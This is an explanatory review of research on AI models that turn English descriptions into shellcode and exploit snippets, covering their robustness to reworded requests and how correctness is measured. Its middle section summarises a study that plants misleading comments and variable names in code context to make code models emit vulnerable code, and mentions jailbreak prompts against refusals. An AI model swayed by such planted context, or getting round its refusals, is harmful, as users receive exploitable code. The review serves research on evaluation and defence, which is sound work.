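# AI systems that write attack code, and whether they can be made more robust

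## What attack-code generators are and what robustness means

An attack-code generator is an AI model that turns a plain-English description into code for a security attack. Research papers usually call it an "offensive code generator". Its intended users are mostly penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems so that they can fix weak points before criminals find them. Experiments published since 2023 have found that small changes in the description often break the generated code, and researchers have tried to make the generators more robust. "Robust" has at least three meanings here, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

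### Exploits, shellcode and one harmless instruction

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner did not intend. Many exploits carry a payload, a short machine-level program that runs inside the vulnerable application after the break-in. Security specialists call this payload shellcode because its classic job is to open a shell, the text interface through which a user gives a computer commands. It can also kill processes or leak data. The 30 shellcode programs used as a test in *Can We Generate Shellcodes via Natural Language?* (Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues, 2022) ran from 12 to 61 lines, with an average of about 27.

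Programmers typically write shellcode in assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions, which a tool called an assembler converts into binary. In assembly, they work with memory addresses and registers instead of ordinary variables. Registers are a few small, fast storage cells inside the processor, and one of them, EAX, holds 32 bits.

A generator's training data might pair the description "zero out the EAX register", which the papers call an "intent", with the snippet `xor eax, eax`. The instruction `xor`, short for exclusive or, compares two values bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so comparing a value with itself gives all zeros. This operation is routine in ordinary software. *Why xor eax, eax?* (Godbolt, 2025) lists `xor` among the 20 instructions that an average Linux desktop executes most, largely because everyday compilers use it to set registers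 to zero.

Other instructions would also satisfy the description. `mov eax, 0` copies the constant zero into the register and is easier to read, but it takes five bytes instead of the two `xor` needs. `sub eax, eax` subtracts the register from itself and is as short as `xor`. The three instructions differ in how they affect the processor's flags, which are single bits that record facts about recent results and that later instructions may depend on. According to Microsoft's *Sure, xor'ing a register with itself is the idiom for zeroing it* (2026), `sub` clears one of these flags, while `xor` leaves it undefined. `mov` changes none of them. When a contributor proposed replacing `mov` with `xor` in the Linux kernel, Roedel (2022) warned on the developers' mailing list that some places use `mov` specifically to keep the flags unchanged.

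So even this tiny request has several right answers, and which of them is right can depend on code that the description never mentions.

### How a generator produces a snippet

Most of the early work treats the task as translation, with English as the source language and code as the target. Given a description $e$, the model assigns a probability to each possible snippet $a$ by multiplying the probabilities of its parts:

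$$p(a \mid e) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid a_{<t},\, e)$$

Here $a_t$ is the next token of the snippet (an instruction, a register name, a comma) and $a_{<t}$ are the tokens already produced. For the example above, the model has to produce `xor`, then `eax`, then a comma, then `eax` again. Every factor of the product depends on the description, so rewording it can change any of these tokens, even when a human would see no change in meaning.

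The model learns these probabilities in two stages. Pre-training uses a large body of ordinary code and text. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples of one task, in this case pairs of descriptions and snippets. CodeBERT, a model used in several of the studies, was pre-trained on six programming languages, including Python and Java, but not assembly. It therefore had to learn assembly entirely from the fine-tuning examples.

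### Why testers want such tools, and why they are hard to build

Writing exploits by hand is slow, and few people can do it well. In *EVIL*, Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2021) wanted to make exploit writing easier for beginners to learn and less work for experienced researchers. Liguori and colleagues (2022) compare the generator to a search engine. A developer who cannot recall a piece of assembly asks for it in English and gets a snippet fitted to the request in under a second. The defensive case for these generators is that a working demonstration of an attack shows a vendor that a flaw is real and gives the vendor a reason to issue a fix.

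Three things make the code hard to generate, one of which is the vocabulary of the descriptions it is generated from. Improta, Liguori and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of AI Offensive Code Generators via Data Augmentation*, note that these descriptions depend on terms that hardly occur in ordinary English, such as register names, and on familiar words in unfamiliar senses, such as "label" for a marked place in a program. Experts also differ in how they use the terms and in how much they spell out. In one failure from the *EVIL* experiments, the description asked for the register ECX to be zeroed and for a number to go into "the lower 8 bits of the register", without giving that part's name, CL. The model zeroed ECX correctly but put the number into part of EAX.

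A second difficulty is that instructions can have side effects, such as changing the processor's flags. Shellcode also often has to meet conditions that ordinary software can ignore. For example, many programs treat a zero byte as the end of a piece of text, so a payload that arrives as text must not contain one, and `mov eax, 0` contains four. An instruction can therefore match its description and still be useless in a particular shellcode, and a single wrong line is enough to stop the shellcode from working.

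Training data is also scarce. Researchers who work on Python can mine the web for examples, and one standard collection has nearly 600,000. But Liguori, Al-Hossami and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shellcode_IA32* that most assembly code online is not shellcode, so someone has to select the programs and, where the original programmer left no comments, write the English descriptions by hand.

### From program analysis to language models

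Automatic exploit generation is older than language models. Earlier systems worked from the vulnerable program, not from an English description. One from 2008 compared a program with its patched version, identified the security checks the patch had added, and searched for inputs that would fail them. Another, published in 2011, searched the possible execution paths through a program's source code for bugs and tried to build a working exploit for any bug that allowed one. ShellSwap, from 2017, took an existing exploit and replaced its payload. The translation models are much narrower tools because they don't analyze a target as these systems do, and only write code for what a human has already decided to do. The *EVIL* paper presents its approach as a complement to program analysis.

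Research on translating descriptions into attack code began with the Shellcode_IA32 dataset in 2021. It held 3,200 pairs of descriptions and code snippets, drawn mainly from shellcode published between 2000 and 2020 for Linux on 32-bit Intel processors. About 16 percent of the descriptions required several lines of code. The best of the first, simple models reproduced the reference snippet exactly in 51 percent of test cases. That figure understates the model's ability, because a different but equally correct instruction doesn't count as an exact match. The dataset has since grown, and Improta and colleagues worked with 5,900 pairs.

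Later the same year, *EVIL* tested whole programs as well as snippets. It covered two languages because attackers often disguise a payload with a Python program and restore it with assembly. The researchers checked the output by hand and found that the better of two models, a fine-tuned CodeBERT, produced code that matched the description for 62 percent of the assembly snippets and 68 percent of the Python ones. Of 20 complete programs in each language, one was entirely correct.

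The 2022 study reported far better figures with the same kind of model, which got 93 percent of snippets correct and produced 16 of 30 complete shellcodes without an error. The two test sets contained different kinds of program, so the difference in results is not a reliable measure of progress. On average, 96 percent of the lines in a program were correct. If errors had occurred independently on each line, only about a third of 27-line programs would have been error-free ($0.96^{27} \approx 0.33$). Slightly more than half were, so the errors were concentrated in particular programs, partly because the scoring marked every line of a multi-line snippet wrong if one of them was.

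Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) extended the work to Windows in *The Power of Words*. They assembled 1,127 samples of attack code, each with a description, in PowerShell, a scripting language that both administrators and intruders use. Without fine-tuning, the three models they tested were close to useless and often answered in Python. After fine-tuning, between 91 and 98 percent of their outputs were valid PowerShell. The researchers also ran the code on an isolated machine and compared the system events it caused with those of the reference code. The overlap score was about 88 percent for the fine-tuned models and 83 percent for ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT also did worse on textual similarity, though it wrote valid PowerShell more often than one of the fine-tuned models. It had only an instruction and a worked example to go on, and that version is now several generations old, so the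 comparison is weak evidence about general models today.

Researchers still use fine-tuning. *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (Bessa, Claro and colleagues, 2026) presents RedShell, a PowerShell generator for penetration testers that the team trained on an existing dataset and samples they curated by hand. Privacy is part of its appeal.

### Three meanings of robustness

In the first sense, a generator is robust if it still produces correct code when honest users word the same request differently. For example, "zero out the EAX register" and "clear EAX" should both produce code that does the job. Improta and colleagues tested this in the best-known study in the field, altering descriptions to imitate what they call "well-intentioned developers". Swapping in near-synonyms lowered the share of correct outputs by about 20 percentage points on average, and leaving words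 out lowered it by about 34.

A related problem arises when the description is defective. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) studies general code models that receive ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions of programming tasks. The users are still honest, but the test is different because a contradictory description may have no right answer, whereas a reworded one has the same right answer as the original. A model that changes its output when the description is defective has therefore not necessarily failed.

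The second sense is resistance to inputs that an adversary has written to make the model go wrong. These might contain invisible characters or a misleading comment in the code the model reads. Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026), in *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, planted such material in comments, documentation and variable names. Across 2,800 trials on four general code models, none of them recent, the share of outputs with a security vulnerability rose from 3.5 to 37.4 percent. The victim is the user, who asked for sound code and received exploitable code.

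The study by Improta and colleagues measures how well a model handles typical variation in the wording of descriptions. They picked the words to replace at random, whereas an adversary would try many changes and keep the one that does the most damage. A model can do well on average and still have a worst case that is easy to find, so their results don't show how it would perform against an adversary. The paper itself contrasts its perturbations, meaning deliberate changes that should keep a description's meaning, with inputs designed to mislead a model. People often describe the study as one about adversarial inputs, which is an easy mistake because the software that swapped the words is called TextAttack and a table of results labels the share of reworded training examples "Advers. Inputs".

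The third sense of robustness is firmness in refusing misuse, where the user is the one with bad intentions. Operators of general chatbots train them to refuse requests for malware, and some users try to get round this with jailbreak prompts, which disguise the request or pressure the model into complying. A jailbreak prompt is also an adversarial input, so the second and third senses overlap, but refusal matters just as much when someone asks for malware openly. This third sense hardly applies to a model fine-tuned only on pairs of descriptions and attack snippets, because every example in its fine-tuning data fulfils the request.

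The EAX request shows how a generator can gain one of these properties without the others. Suppose a generator handles "zero out the EAX register" but fails on "wipe EAX", and its developers retrain it on more varied wording until both descriptions produce `xor eax, eax`. It is now more robust in the first sense. Now suppose an adversary adds a comment to the surrounding code, falsely claiming that this project keeps the value in EBX, another register. Training on synonyms has not taught the model which text to trust, so it may well zero the wrong register. Nor has it taught the model to refuse requests. The model now carries out a wider range of them, whoever makes them. Improta and colleagues describe the person who builds such a generator as "an attacker or defender", and the added robustness would help either one.

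## How researchers judge whether generated attack code is correct

The claims researchers can make about robustness depend on how they decide which outputs are correct. If rewording a request makes a generator switch from `xor eax, eax` to `sub eax, eax`, its answer is still correct, but a researcher who counts only exact copies of the stored answer will record a failure. A measure that gives little weight to a single letter can also make a fragile model look robust, because an answer that names the wrong register may differ from the right one by only one letter.

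### Measures that compare text

Most automatic measures compare the generated code with a reference snippet, the dataset makers' own answer for the same description. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) shows the weakness of this comparison with two small requests.

The first request is to copy the contents of EAX into EDX. The reference is `mov edx, eax`, but a model might write `push eax` and then `pop edx`. `push eax` copies EAX onto the stack, an area of memory where the last value stored is the first one removed, and `pop edx` moves that value into EDX, so this version is also correct. The second request is to clear EDX and put 5 in its lowest byte, DL. The reference is `xor edx, edx` followed by `mov dl, 5`. If the model writes `mov bl, 5` on the second line, the 5 goes into EBX instead and the answer is wrong.

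| Measure (1 = identical to the reference) | Copy by way of the stack (correct) | BL instead of DL (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Exact match scores generated code 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer never scores 1 as long as the reference is right. Edit distance is the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, converted to a score between 0 and 1.

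BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the runs of consecutive words or symbols that the output shares with the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four. The ROUGE measures are similar. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence that the two texts share in the same order, and ROUGE-4 counts only runs of exactly four. Measures that count long runs suit prose better than assembly, where the average snippet in the 2022 study had fewer than five words and symbols. The output `add eax, ebx` scored zero on ROUGE-4 even though it was identical to its reference, because it is too short to contain a run of four.

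Another problem with code is that unrelated programs in the same language share many sequences because the grammar requires them. *CrystalBLEU* (2022) presents a version of BLEU that leaves the most frequent sequences out of the score. *David vs. Goliath* (2025), which used CrystalBLEU on code for driving simulations, reports that CrystalBLEU's inventors recommend dropping between 100 and 1,000 of these sequences for Java and C++, and found that it separates equivalent from different code better than BLEU does. That advice may not carry over to assembly, where a very common sequence such as `xor eax, eax` can be the whole answer. CrystalBLEU also can't show that the copy by way of the stack is equivalent to `mov edx, eax`, because the two share no sequence longer than a single register name.

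### Assemblers, human judges and three kinds of accuracy

Another test is to run the snippet through an assembler, which either accepts it or reports an error. But the assembler checks only syntax, so it accepts `mov bl, 5` whether or not that is the instruction requested. In the 2022 study, the assembler accepted 72 percent of the snippets that human judges had marked wrong.

Human judges compare the output with the description instead of the reference, so they can accept the copy made through the stack and reject the wrong byte. Researchers in this field check every other measure against human verdicts, but human judging is slow. For their 2023 study of reworded descriptions, Improta and colleagues had three judges with expertise in assembly assess every output independently and settle disagreements by discussion. Each snippet took about ten seconds, and the total came to roughly 100 hours.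 The judges were among the paper's authors, and even experts can overlook a side effect such as a changed flag.

The same study reports its results as three percentages. Syntactic accuracy is the share of outputs that the assembler accepts. Semantic accuracy is the share that do what the description asks. Robust accuracy covers only the descriptions that the model handled correctly before the researchers altered them, and gives the share it still handles correctly afterwards:

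$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{correct before and after}}}{N_{\text{correct before}}} \times 100$$

Suppose a model answers seven of ten descriptions correctly, and a researcher then rewords all ten. The assembler accepts nine of the new outputs, so syntactic accuracy after the rewording is 90 percent. Five outputs are correct, four from the original seven and one that the model had previously got wrong. Semantic accuracy has fallen from 70 to 50 percent, and robust accuracy is 4/7, or about 57 percent. The fall in semantic accuracy understates the damage because the new success offsets one of the three new failures. Robust accuracy counts all three failures but doesn't measure how good the model was to begin with. A model that got only one of the ten descriptions right, and still got it right after the rewording, would have a robust accuracy of 100 percent, so readers need both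 figures.

### Which text measures agree with human judges

*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* examined which automatic measures can replace human evaluation. The researchers trained two models, CodeBERT and a simpler network without pre-training, on one dataset of about 3,700 pairs of descriptions and assembly snippets and another of 15,500 pairs in Python, holding back a tenth of each for testing. They judged the outputs by hand, then scored the same outputs with 23 automatic measures.

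The judges found 53 percent of the assembly outputs correct, while the automatic measures ranged from 17 to 87 percent. The choice of measure alone could therefore make the same models look very poor or very good. Even an average that matches the judges' figure can mislead. One version of ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, averaged exactly 53 percent, but only because it scored correct snippets too low (0.74) and wrong ones too high (0.28), and these errors cancelled out.

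Liguori and colleagues therefore also checked how well each metric agreed with the judges on individual snippets, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For assembly, exact match correlated best with the judges' scores, at 0.81 and 0.78 for the two models. For Python, edit distance correlated best, but only at 0.57. ROUGE-4 and BLEU-4 were the worst in both languages, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.23. Python offers more ways to write the same thing, which explains much of the difference. Among correct outputs, 79 percent of the assembly snippets were identical to the reference, compared with 43 percent of the Python ones.

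A second study, *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues, 2023), ranked the measures differently. It used a larger assembly dataset and five models, and edit distance (0.69) beat exact match (0.59), with BLEU-4 slightly behind at 0.56. The study's averages imply that about two thirds of the correct answers were identical to the reference, a smaller share than in the first study, which would explain some of exact match's decline. No text measure seems to be a safe default, even within one language.

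### Running the code on unknown values

The main purpose of that second study was to introduce ACCA, short for Assembly Code Correctness Assessment, a program that tries to judge what the code does. It works in four steps:

1. ACCA compares the output with the reference as text. If they are identical, it marks the output correct and stops.
2. Otherwise it adds the few lines that turn each snippet into a complete program and assembles both. If a snippet mentions a label from elsewhere in the original program, ACCA supplies a stand-in that leads straight to the exit, then tries again. An output that still fails to assemble counts as wrong.
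3. It runs both programs symbolically from the same starting state.
4. It compares the final states, meaning the registers, the flags, the values on the stack and the conditions under which the program reaches each ending. Every ending of one program must match an ending of the other.

Symbolic execution replaces actual numbers with unknowns. *Fast, Fine-Grained Equivalence Checking for Neural Decompilers* (2025) describes this as testing a program on all inputs at once. If EAX starts with an unknown value *a*, then `mov edx, eax` leaves *a* in EDX. The other version puts *a* onto the stack and then into EDX, so both versions give the same result whatever number *a* stands for. In the second example, the reference leaves 5 in EDX, while the faulty output leaves 0 there and changes EBX. Where a program branches, ACCA follows each branch and records its condition, such as "EAX equals EBX".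 A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, handles these conditions.

No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) explains that practical checks therefore have to set bounds. If ACCA has not finished a check after 100 steps, it stops and marks the output wrong, which happened with 16 of the 2,950 outputs in its trial.

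In that trial ACCA agreed with the human judges on about 93 percent of outputs, and its correlation with them averaged 0.84, well above that of any text measure. It took about 0.2 seconds per snippet, compared with about 20 seconds for a person. Cotroneo and colleagues also had ChatGPT 3.5 judge the outputs. Its correlation with the human verdicts was 0.34 when given the description and 0.64 when given the reference, but the model is so old that these results are weak evidence about current ones.

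### What ACCA gets wrong

ACCA is stricter than human judges. It passed 65 percent of the outputs, while the judges passed 71 percent, and in about 99 percent of the disagreements it rejected an output they accepted. One cause is that it compares every register, including those the description doesn't specify. In one example, the task was to put a zero on the stack. The reference cleared EDX and pushed it, while the model cleared EAX and pushed that. Both put a zero on the stack but left different values in the registers, so ACCA marked the output wrong.

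Flags are another cause, and the strictness is easier to defend here. `add eax, 1` and `inc eax` both add one to EAX, but only `add` changes the carry flag, which records whether a sum overflowed. The judges tended to treat the two as equivalent, but they are equivalent only if no later code reads that flag.

A checker with access to the later code can settle such cases. *sail-x86* (2026) describes one that compares memory and only the registers and flags that the rest of the program still needs. Its developers asked GPT-6 Astra to shorten blocks of ordinary assembly from seven widely used programs. Of the 789 shorter versions it proposed, the checker proved 714 equivalent to the originals and refuted 41. All but two of the refuted versions had deleted an instruction that moves the stack pointer. The block itself no longer needed that instruction, but the code after it did. This approach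 requires the surrounding program, which snippets in shellcode datasets often lack.

*No More Translation at Runtime* (2026), a paper on translating programs from one type of processor to another, relaxes the comparison differently. Its checker searches for any pairing of registers that makes the two snippets agree. It would therefore accept the answer that used EAX instead of EDX to push a zero. But it would also accept `xor ebx, ebx` as an answer to "clear EAX", so it is too lenient for descriptions that name a register.

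ACCA's false acceptances are rarer but more worrying. In one, the description specified a jump only if a counter was not zero, but the model wrote an unconditional jump. In another, the model left out a label that the description specified. Since every stand-in label leads to the same exit, a jump to the wrong label would presumably pass too. The list of what ACCA compares also omits memory outside the stack, so ACCA could miss a value written to the wrong address.

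ACCA also doesn't check for zero bytes, which many payloads must avoid. It would probably accept `and eax, 0` in place of `xor eax, eax` because both leave the processor in the same state, even though the machine code for `and eax, 0` contains a zero byte.

*Reading between the Lines* (Improta, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) used ACCA to measure the semantic accuracy of nine models, but the resulting figures are probably too low and behave much like exact-match scores. In one test, a model scored 58.2 percent on ACCA and 61.8 percent on exact match, which should be impossible because ACCA passes every exact match. The researchers may have cleaned up the text differently for the two measures. In several other tests the two scores were almost the same, whereas in ACCA's own trial it counted about 18 percentage points more of the output as correct than exact match did.

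### Whether test suites would do better

Researchers who study ordinary code have largely moved from text measures to running the code on prepared tests, as *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024) reports. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* outputs passes all the tests. If a model produces *n* outputs for a task and *c* of them pass, the estimate is

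$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If three out of ten generated samples pass, pass@1 is 30 percent and pass@5 is about 92 percent. A large *k* can therefore hide much of a model's unreliability, which is a drawback when measuring robustness.

Improta and colleagues reject pass@k for shellcode for other reasons. The correct behaviour depends on the processor, on what the registers hold beforehand and on side effects such as changed flags and requests to the operating system. A shell opening doesn't show that every instruction was correct. They also point out that running malicious payloads is unsafe.

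These objections are strong for whole payloads but weaker for the short snippets that make up most of the data. *BinMetric* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the analysis of compiled programs, tests assembly that models write from descriptions by running it on prepared test cases in an isolated container. For the request about DL, a tester could put an arbitrary number in EDX, run the snippet and check whether EDX now holds 5. The faulty version would fail. Such a test can also ignore registers that the description does not specify, which avoids ACCA's most common mistake.

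Researchers can also run large numbers of tests without serious difficulty. The developers of *sail-x86* ran about 140,000 single-instruction tests on each of two processors. They ran each test twice, first filling the registers with zeros and then with ones, to expose changes that one starting state might hide. Deciding which results the test should check for each description is the part that takes human effort.

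Tests miss cases that nobody thought to include. If EAX and EBX differ in every test, the tests never show what a snippet does when the two registers are equal, while symbolic execution covers both cases. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) combined the two methods in a system that repairs source code recovered from compiled programs. The system turned each difference that the symbolic comparison found into a concrete input and ran the code on it to confirm the fault. After a single round of repair, the average share of tests passed was 3.2 percentage points higher with this feedback than with feedback from the tests alone.

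## Experiments that change the wording of the request

Researchers can test whether a generator depends on particular wording by rephrasing a request without changing its meaning and checking whether the code is still correct. The hard part is preserving the meaning, because a good model will look fragile if the new wording calls for different code. Improta and colleagues therefore put much of their effort into checking the altered descriptions. They first posted their study in 2023 and revised it in 2024, adding a third model and a survey of human readers.

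### How the researchers altered the descriptions

Word substitution replaces a word with a near-synonym. Software usually finds candidates by representing each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses lie close together. But words can be close without being synonyms. Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022) give "father" and "mother" as an example in *Can NMT Understand Me?*, an earlier, smaller study by the same group. Dictionary synonyms can also be wrong in context. One dictionary lists "shift" as a synonym of "clear", but shifting a register moves its bits sideways, while clearing it sets them all to zero.

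Improta and colleagues used several rules to choose replacement words. The new word had to be among the 20 nearest neighbours of the old one, in a set of vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, had to exceed 0.8. Both words also had to be the same part of speech. In "Store the shellcode pointer in the ESI register", software without these rules treated "store" as a noun and replaced it with "stock", while software with the rules replaced it with "save".

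The researchers left technical words unchanged. To identify them, they compared their dataset with an 832-page book about the English language. A word counted as technical if it was at least 50 times as frequent in the dataset as in the book, or if it never appeared in the book. This rule covers "stack" and "pointer" as well as names such as EAX.

The software then replaced 10 percent of the remaining words, or at least one. Descriptions in the dataset average about nine words, so it usually changed only one. The result was not always good English. One description that began "subtract the contents of al" became "deducting the contents of al", though a human reader would still understand it.

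Word omission deletes one of three kinds of word: verbs, structural words such as "register" and "function", or names. It can turn "copy 0x4 into the BL register", where 0x4 is the number 4, into "0x4 into the BL register", "copy 0x4 into the BL" or "copy 0x4 into the register". The researchers never deleted two kinds from the same description. If deleting every word of one kind changed the sentence too much, the software tried deleting fewer of them, and if that also failed, it left the description unchanged.

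### Whether the altered descriptions kept their meaning

To check all 5,900 descriptions, the researchers used a language model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. They compared the vectors before and after each change and took a similarity above 0.80 as a sign that the meaning had survived.

| Change to the description | Median similarity | Share above 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution with the rules | 0.97 | 96.2% |
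| Substitution without the rules | 0.93 | 92.9% |
| Verbs omitted | 0.92 | 95.0% |
| Structural words omitted | 0.90 | 86.0% |
| Names omitted | 0.88 | 74.6% |

The experiments used only descriptions that scored above 0.80. A cut-off of 0.90 would have excluded about a fifth of the substitutions and nearly half of the omissions.

This check is fairly loose. Substitution without the rules, which produced "Stock the shellcode pointer", passed almost as often as substitution with them. Omitting verbs scored best among the omissions, although the verb often determines the operation. Improta and colleagues give the example of "Multiply the contents of the EAX and EBX registers", which could equally be a request to add if the verb is removed. Two sentences that share most of their words tend to get a high similarity score even when the missing word is essential to the meaning.

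The survey tested the cut-off against human opinion. The 31 participants, 19 from the researchers' own group and 12 students on security courses, knew software security and shellcode. Each received 50 altered descriptions, ten for each type of change, alongside the original description and the code. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the altered version still described the code accurately. Not everyone finished, and the survey collected 1,104 ratings.

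About 85 percent of the ratings for descriptions above the cut-off were 3 or higher, and about 71 percent of the ratings for those below it were 1 or 2, so the similarity score broadly matches human judgement. But a 3 meant only "some confidence", and the remaining 15 percent or so of ratings above the cut-off were 1 or 2.

The participants also had an easier task than the models. Someone who can see the instruction `mov bl, 4` will readily agree that "copy 0x4 into the register" describes it, but no one could tell from the description alone that the register is BL.

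### What happened to the generated code

The researchers fine-tuned three models on the original descriptions and tested them on 590 others, first as written and then altered. The models were Seq2Seq, an older type of translation network with no pre-training, and CodeBERT and the newer CodeT5+, both pre-trained on code. The last column of the table gives robust accuracy, the share of descriptions a model got right as written that it also got right after the change.

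| Model | Test descriptions | Syntactic accuracy | Semantic accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Original | 95% | 65% | – |
| | Words substituted | 86% | 51% | 66% |
| | Words omitted | 81% | 33% | 45% |
| CodeBERT | Original | 93% | 69% | – |
| | Words substituted | 89% | 49% | 68% |
| | Words omitted | 67% | 32% | 44% |
| CodeT5+ | Original | 90% | 69% | – |
| | Words substituted | 73% | 42% | 58% |
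| | Words omitted | 75% | 37% | 51% |

With 590 test items, chance would move a score by about two percentage points, so the falls are too large to be due to chance. Differences of two or three points between models mean little, especially as the researchers used only one random split of the data into training and test sets.

Semantic accuracy fell further than syntactic accuracy in every case. After substitution, CodeBERT still wrote valid assembly for 89 percent of the descriptions, but only 49 percent of its answers were correct. An assembler would therefore not catch many of the new errors. When "subtract" became "deducting" in the example above, a model that had correctly written `sub bl, al` wrote `or al, bl` instead. This is a valid instruction, but it performs a different operation and puts the result in a different register.

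If all 590 items count towards the results for CodeT5+ under substitution, the model got about 407 right with the original wording (69 percent). After the change, it still got about 236 of these right (58 percent of 407) and got about 171 wrong. Its new total was about 248 (42 percent of 590), so it must also have got right about 12 of the 183 items it had previously got wrong.

By the same calculation, Seq2Seq and CodeBERT each lost about 130 correct answers to substitution, but Seq2Seq gained about 48 new ones and CodeBERT only about 12. Semantic accuracy therefore fell by 14 points for Seq2Seq and 20 for CodeBERT, even though they kept almost the same share of their earlier successes. Improta and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models were more sensitive to the altered wording than Seq2Seq. The robust accuracies support this for CodeT5+ under substitution, but not for CodeBERT, and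 under omission CodeT5+ kept a larger share of its successes than either of the others.

With the original wording, the models were also less accurate on longer answers, averaging about 71 percent correct on the 449 test items that called for a single line of code and 56 percent on the 141 that called for several. Under substitution, robust accuracy was about the same for both lengths, and for CodeT5+ it was at least as high on the longer snippets, so the gap did not widen much. Omission did more harm to the longer snippets, probably because their descriptions contain several names and values that must each end up on the right line.

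According to Improta and colleagues, omitting words does more damage because models learn to copy some words from the description into the code. For example, a model given "zero out the EAX register" can copy the register's name into `xor eax, eax`, but it can't do so if the description leaves the name out.

A comparison of word frequencies supports this explanation. The researchers measured how far each test set differed from the training descriptions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The original test set scored 0.29, the three kinds of omission between 0.36 and 0.38, and substitution 0.40. Substitution made the descriptions less like the training data than omission did, yet it did less damage, so the loss of information must account for some of the failures, not just unfamiliar wording.

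### When a deleted word leaves no single right answer

If a description no longer contains the information needed to write the correct code, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks robustness. For example, removing the register name from "zero out the EAX register" leaves "zero out the register", which could refer to any of the eight general-purpose registers on a 32-bit Intel processor. The answer `xor ebx, ebx` fits the shortened description, but a judge who compares it with the original description will mark it wrong.

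Liguori and colleagues recognized this problem in their 2022 paper. They define semantic accuracy as correctness according to the original description, and also describe "perturbation accuracy", which counts an output as correct if it answers the altered description. By that measure, `xor ebx, ebx` would be correct. The difference between the two figures would give an idea of how many failures come from missing information, but neither the 2022 experiment nor the larger study reports perturbation accuracy.

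The 2022 experiment separates two kinds of omission that the larger study combines into one figure, but it did not test the omission of names. It used 305 test descriptions and a weak Seq2Seq model that got 23 percent of them right with the original wording. Accuracy fell to 18 percent after substitution, 15 percent without verbs and 21 percent without structural words, though the last drop is small enough to be chance. Removing verbs reduced accuracy the most, although it scored best in the later similarity check. Without verbs, the model tended to write shorter, simpler code, which the researchers judged to be valid assembly slightly more often than before.

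*When Prompts Go Wrong* treats missing details as a defect in the request, and notes that a human developer would normally ask for clarification when a description is unclear. The models tested were poor at telling clear descriptions from unclear ones, scoring between −0.1 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 means perfect classification and 0 means guessing. Unclear descriptions lowered the share of programs that passed their tests by 20 to 40 percentage points.

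A model can also answer consistently when the description is incomplete. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, repeatedly gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models the same programming tasks. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed text with different kinds of number. Claude always returned the largest number, but the hidden tests required the largest whole number. On a set of short Python tasks, models settled on a single wrong interpretation about 10 percent of the time with the original descriptions, and more than 50 percent of the time with descriptions deliberately made unclear. A generator asked to "zero out the register" could likewise choose EBX every time, and its user would get no sign that the request hadn't named a register.

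Improta and colleagues reply that people leave such details out because the context supplies them. Some of this context is convention, such as shellcode authors typically using ESI to hold the address of the encoded shellcode and ECX to count loop repetitions. Context can also come from the previous line. After "zero out BL", a programmer who reads "copy 0x4 into the register" will assume the register is BL.

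Improta and colleagues' main example is an instruction to subtract 8 from "the current byte in ESI", followed by "Negate it". The expected code for the second instruction is `not esi`, but the models wrote `not var`, with a placeholder instead of the register's name. The researchers argue that a human developer would immediately know that "it" means ESI.

ESI holds the address of the byte, so "it" could mean either ESI or the byte itself. "Negate" is also ambiguous, because it could mean `not`, which flips every bit, or `neg`, which changes a number's sign. Two competent programmers could read both descriptions and still give different answers.

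The reply is stronger as an argument about usefulness. People write instructions in sequence and avoid repeating themselves, and a generator that can't handle this will frustrate them. But the models in this experiment received each description on its own, without the line that would have identified the register. Their failure shows that the tool needs more input, but not that the models would still fail with that context. *Reading between the Lines*, a later paper by the same group, gives models the preceding instructions.

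Some omission failures are clearly model errors. One model handled "call _myfunc function" correctly, but when the word "function" was removed, it wrote an instruction that makes a request to the operating system, even though the name still identified what to call. The larger study gives one figure for all omissions, so it doesn't show how many failures were of this kind and how many came from requests with no single correct answer.

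The substitution results are better evidence of fragility. The models lost between 32 and 42 percent of their earlier successes. Even if 15 percent of the substitutions had changed the meaning, in line with the share of low ratings in the survey, and all of those had caused failures, they would explain less than half of the losses.

### Whether newer models are still sensitive

All three models in these experiments are now old and small. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) ran a related experiment in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, last revised in November 2026. They searched for the smallest change in wording that makes a model write a program that behaves differently. They used 900 Java tasks, none of them attack code, and generated an average of about 236 rewordings per task by replacing up to five words with close neighbours. They tried the rewordings from most to least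 similar to the original and stopped at the first failure.

On average, the first failure came when two or three words had been replaced by their second- or third-closest neighbours. The models typically handled about a dozen milder rewordings before that, so this average doesn't mean that any change of that size breaks the code. Failures came sooner on more complex tasks.

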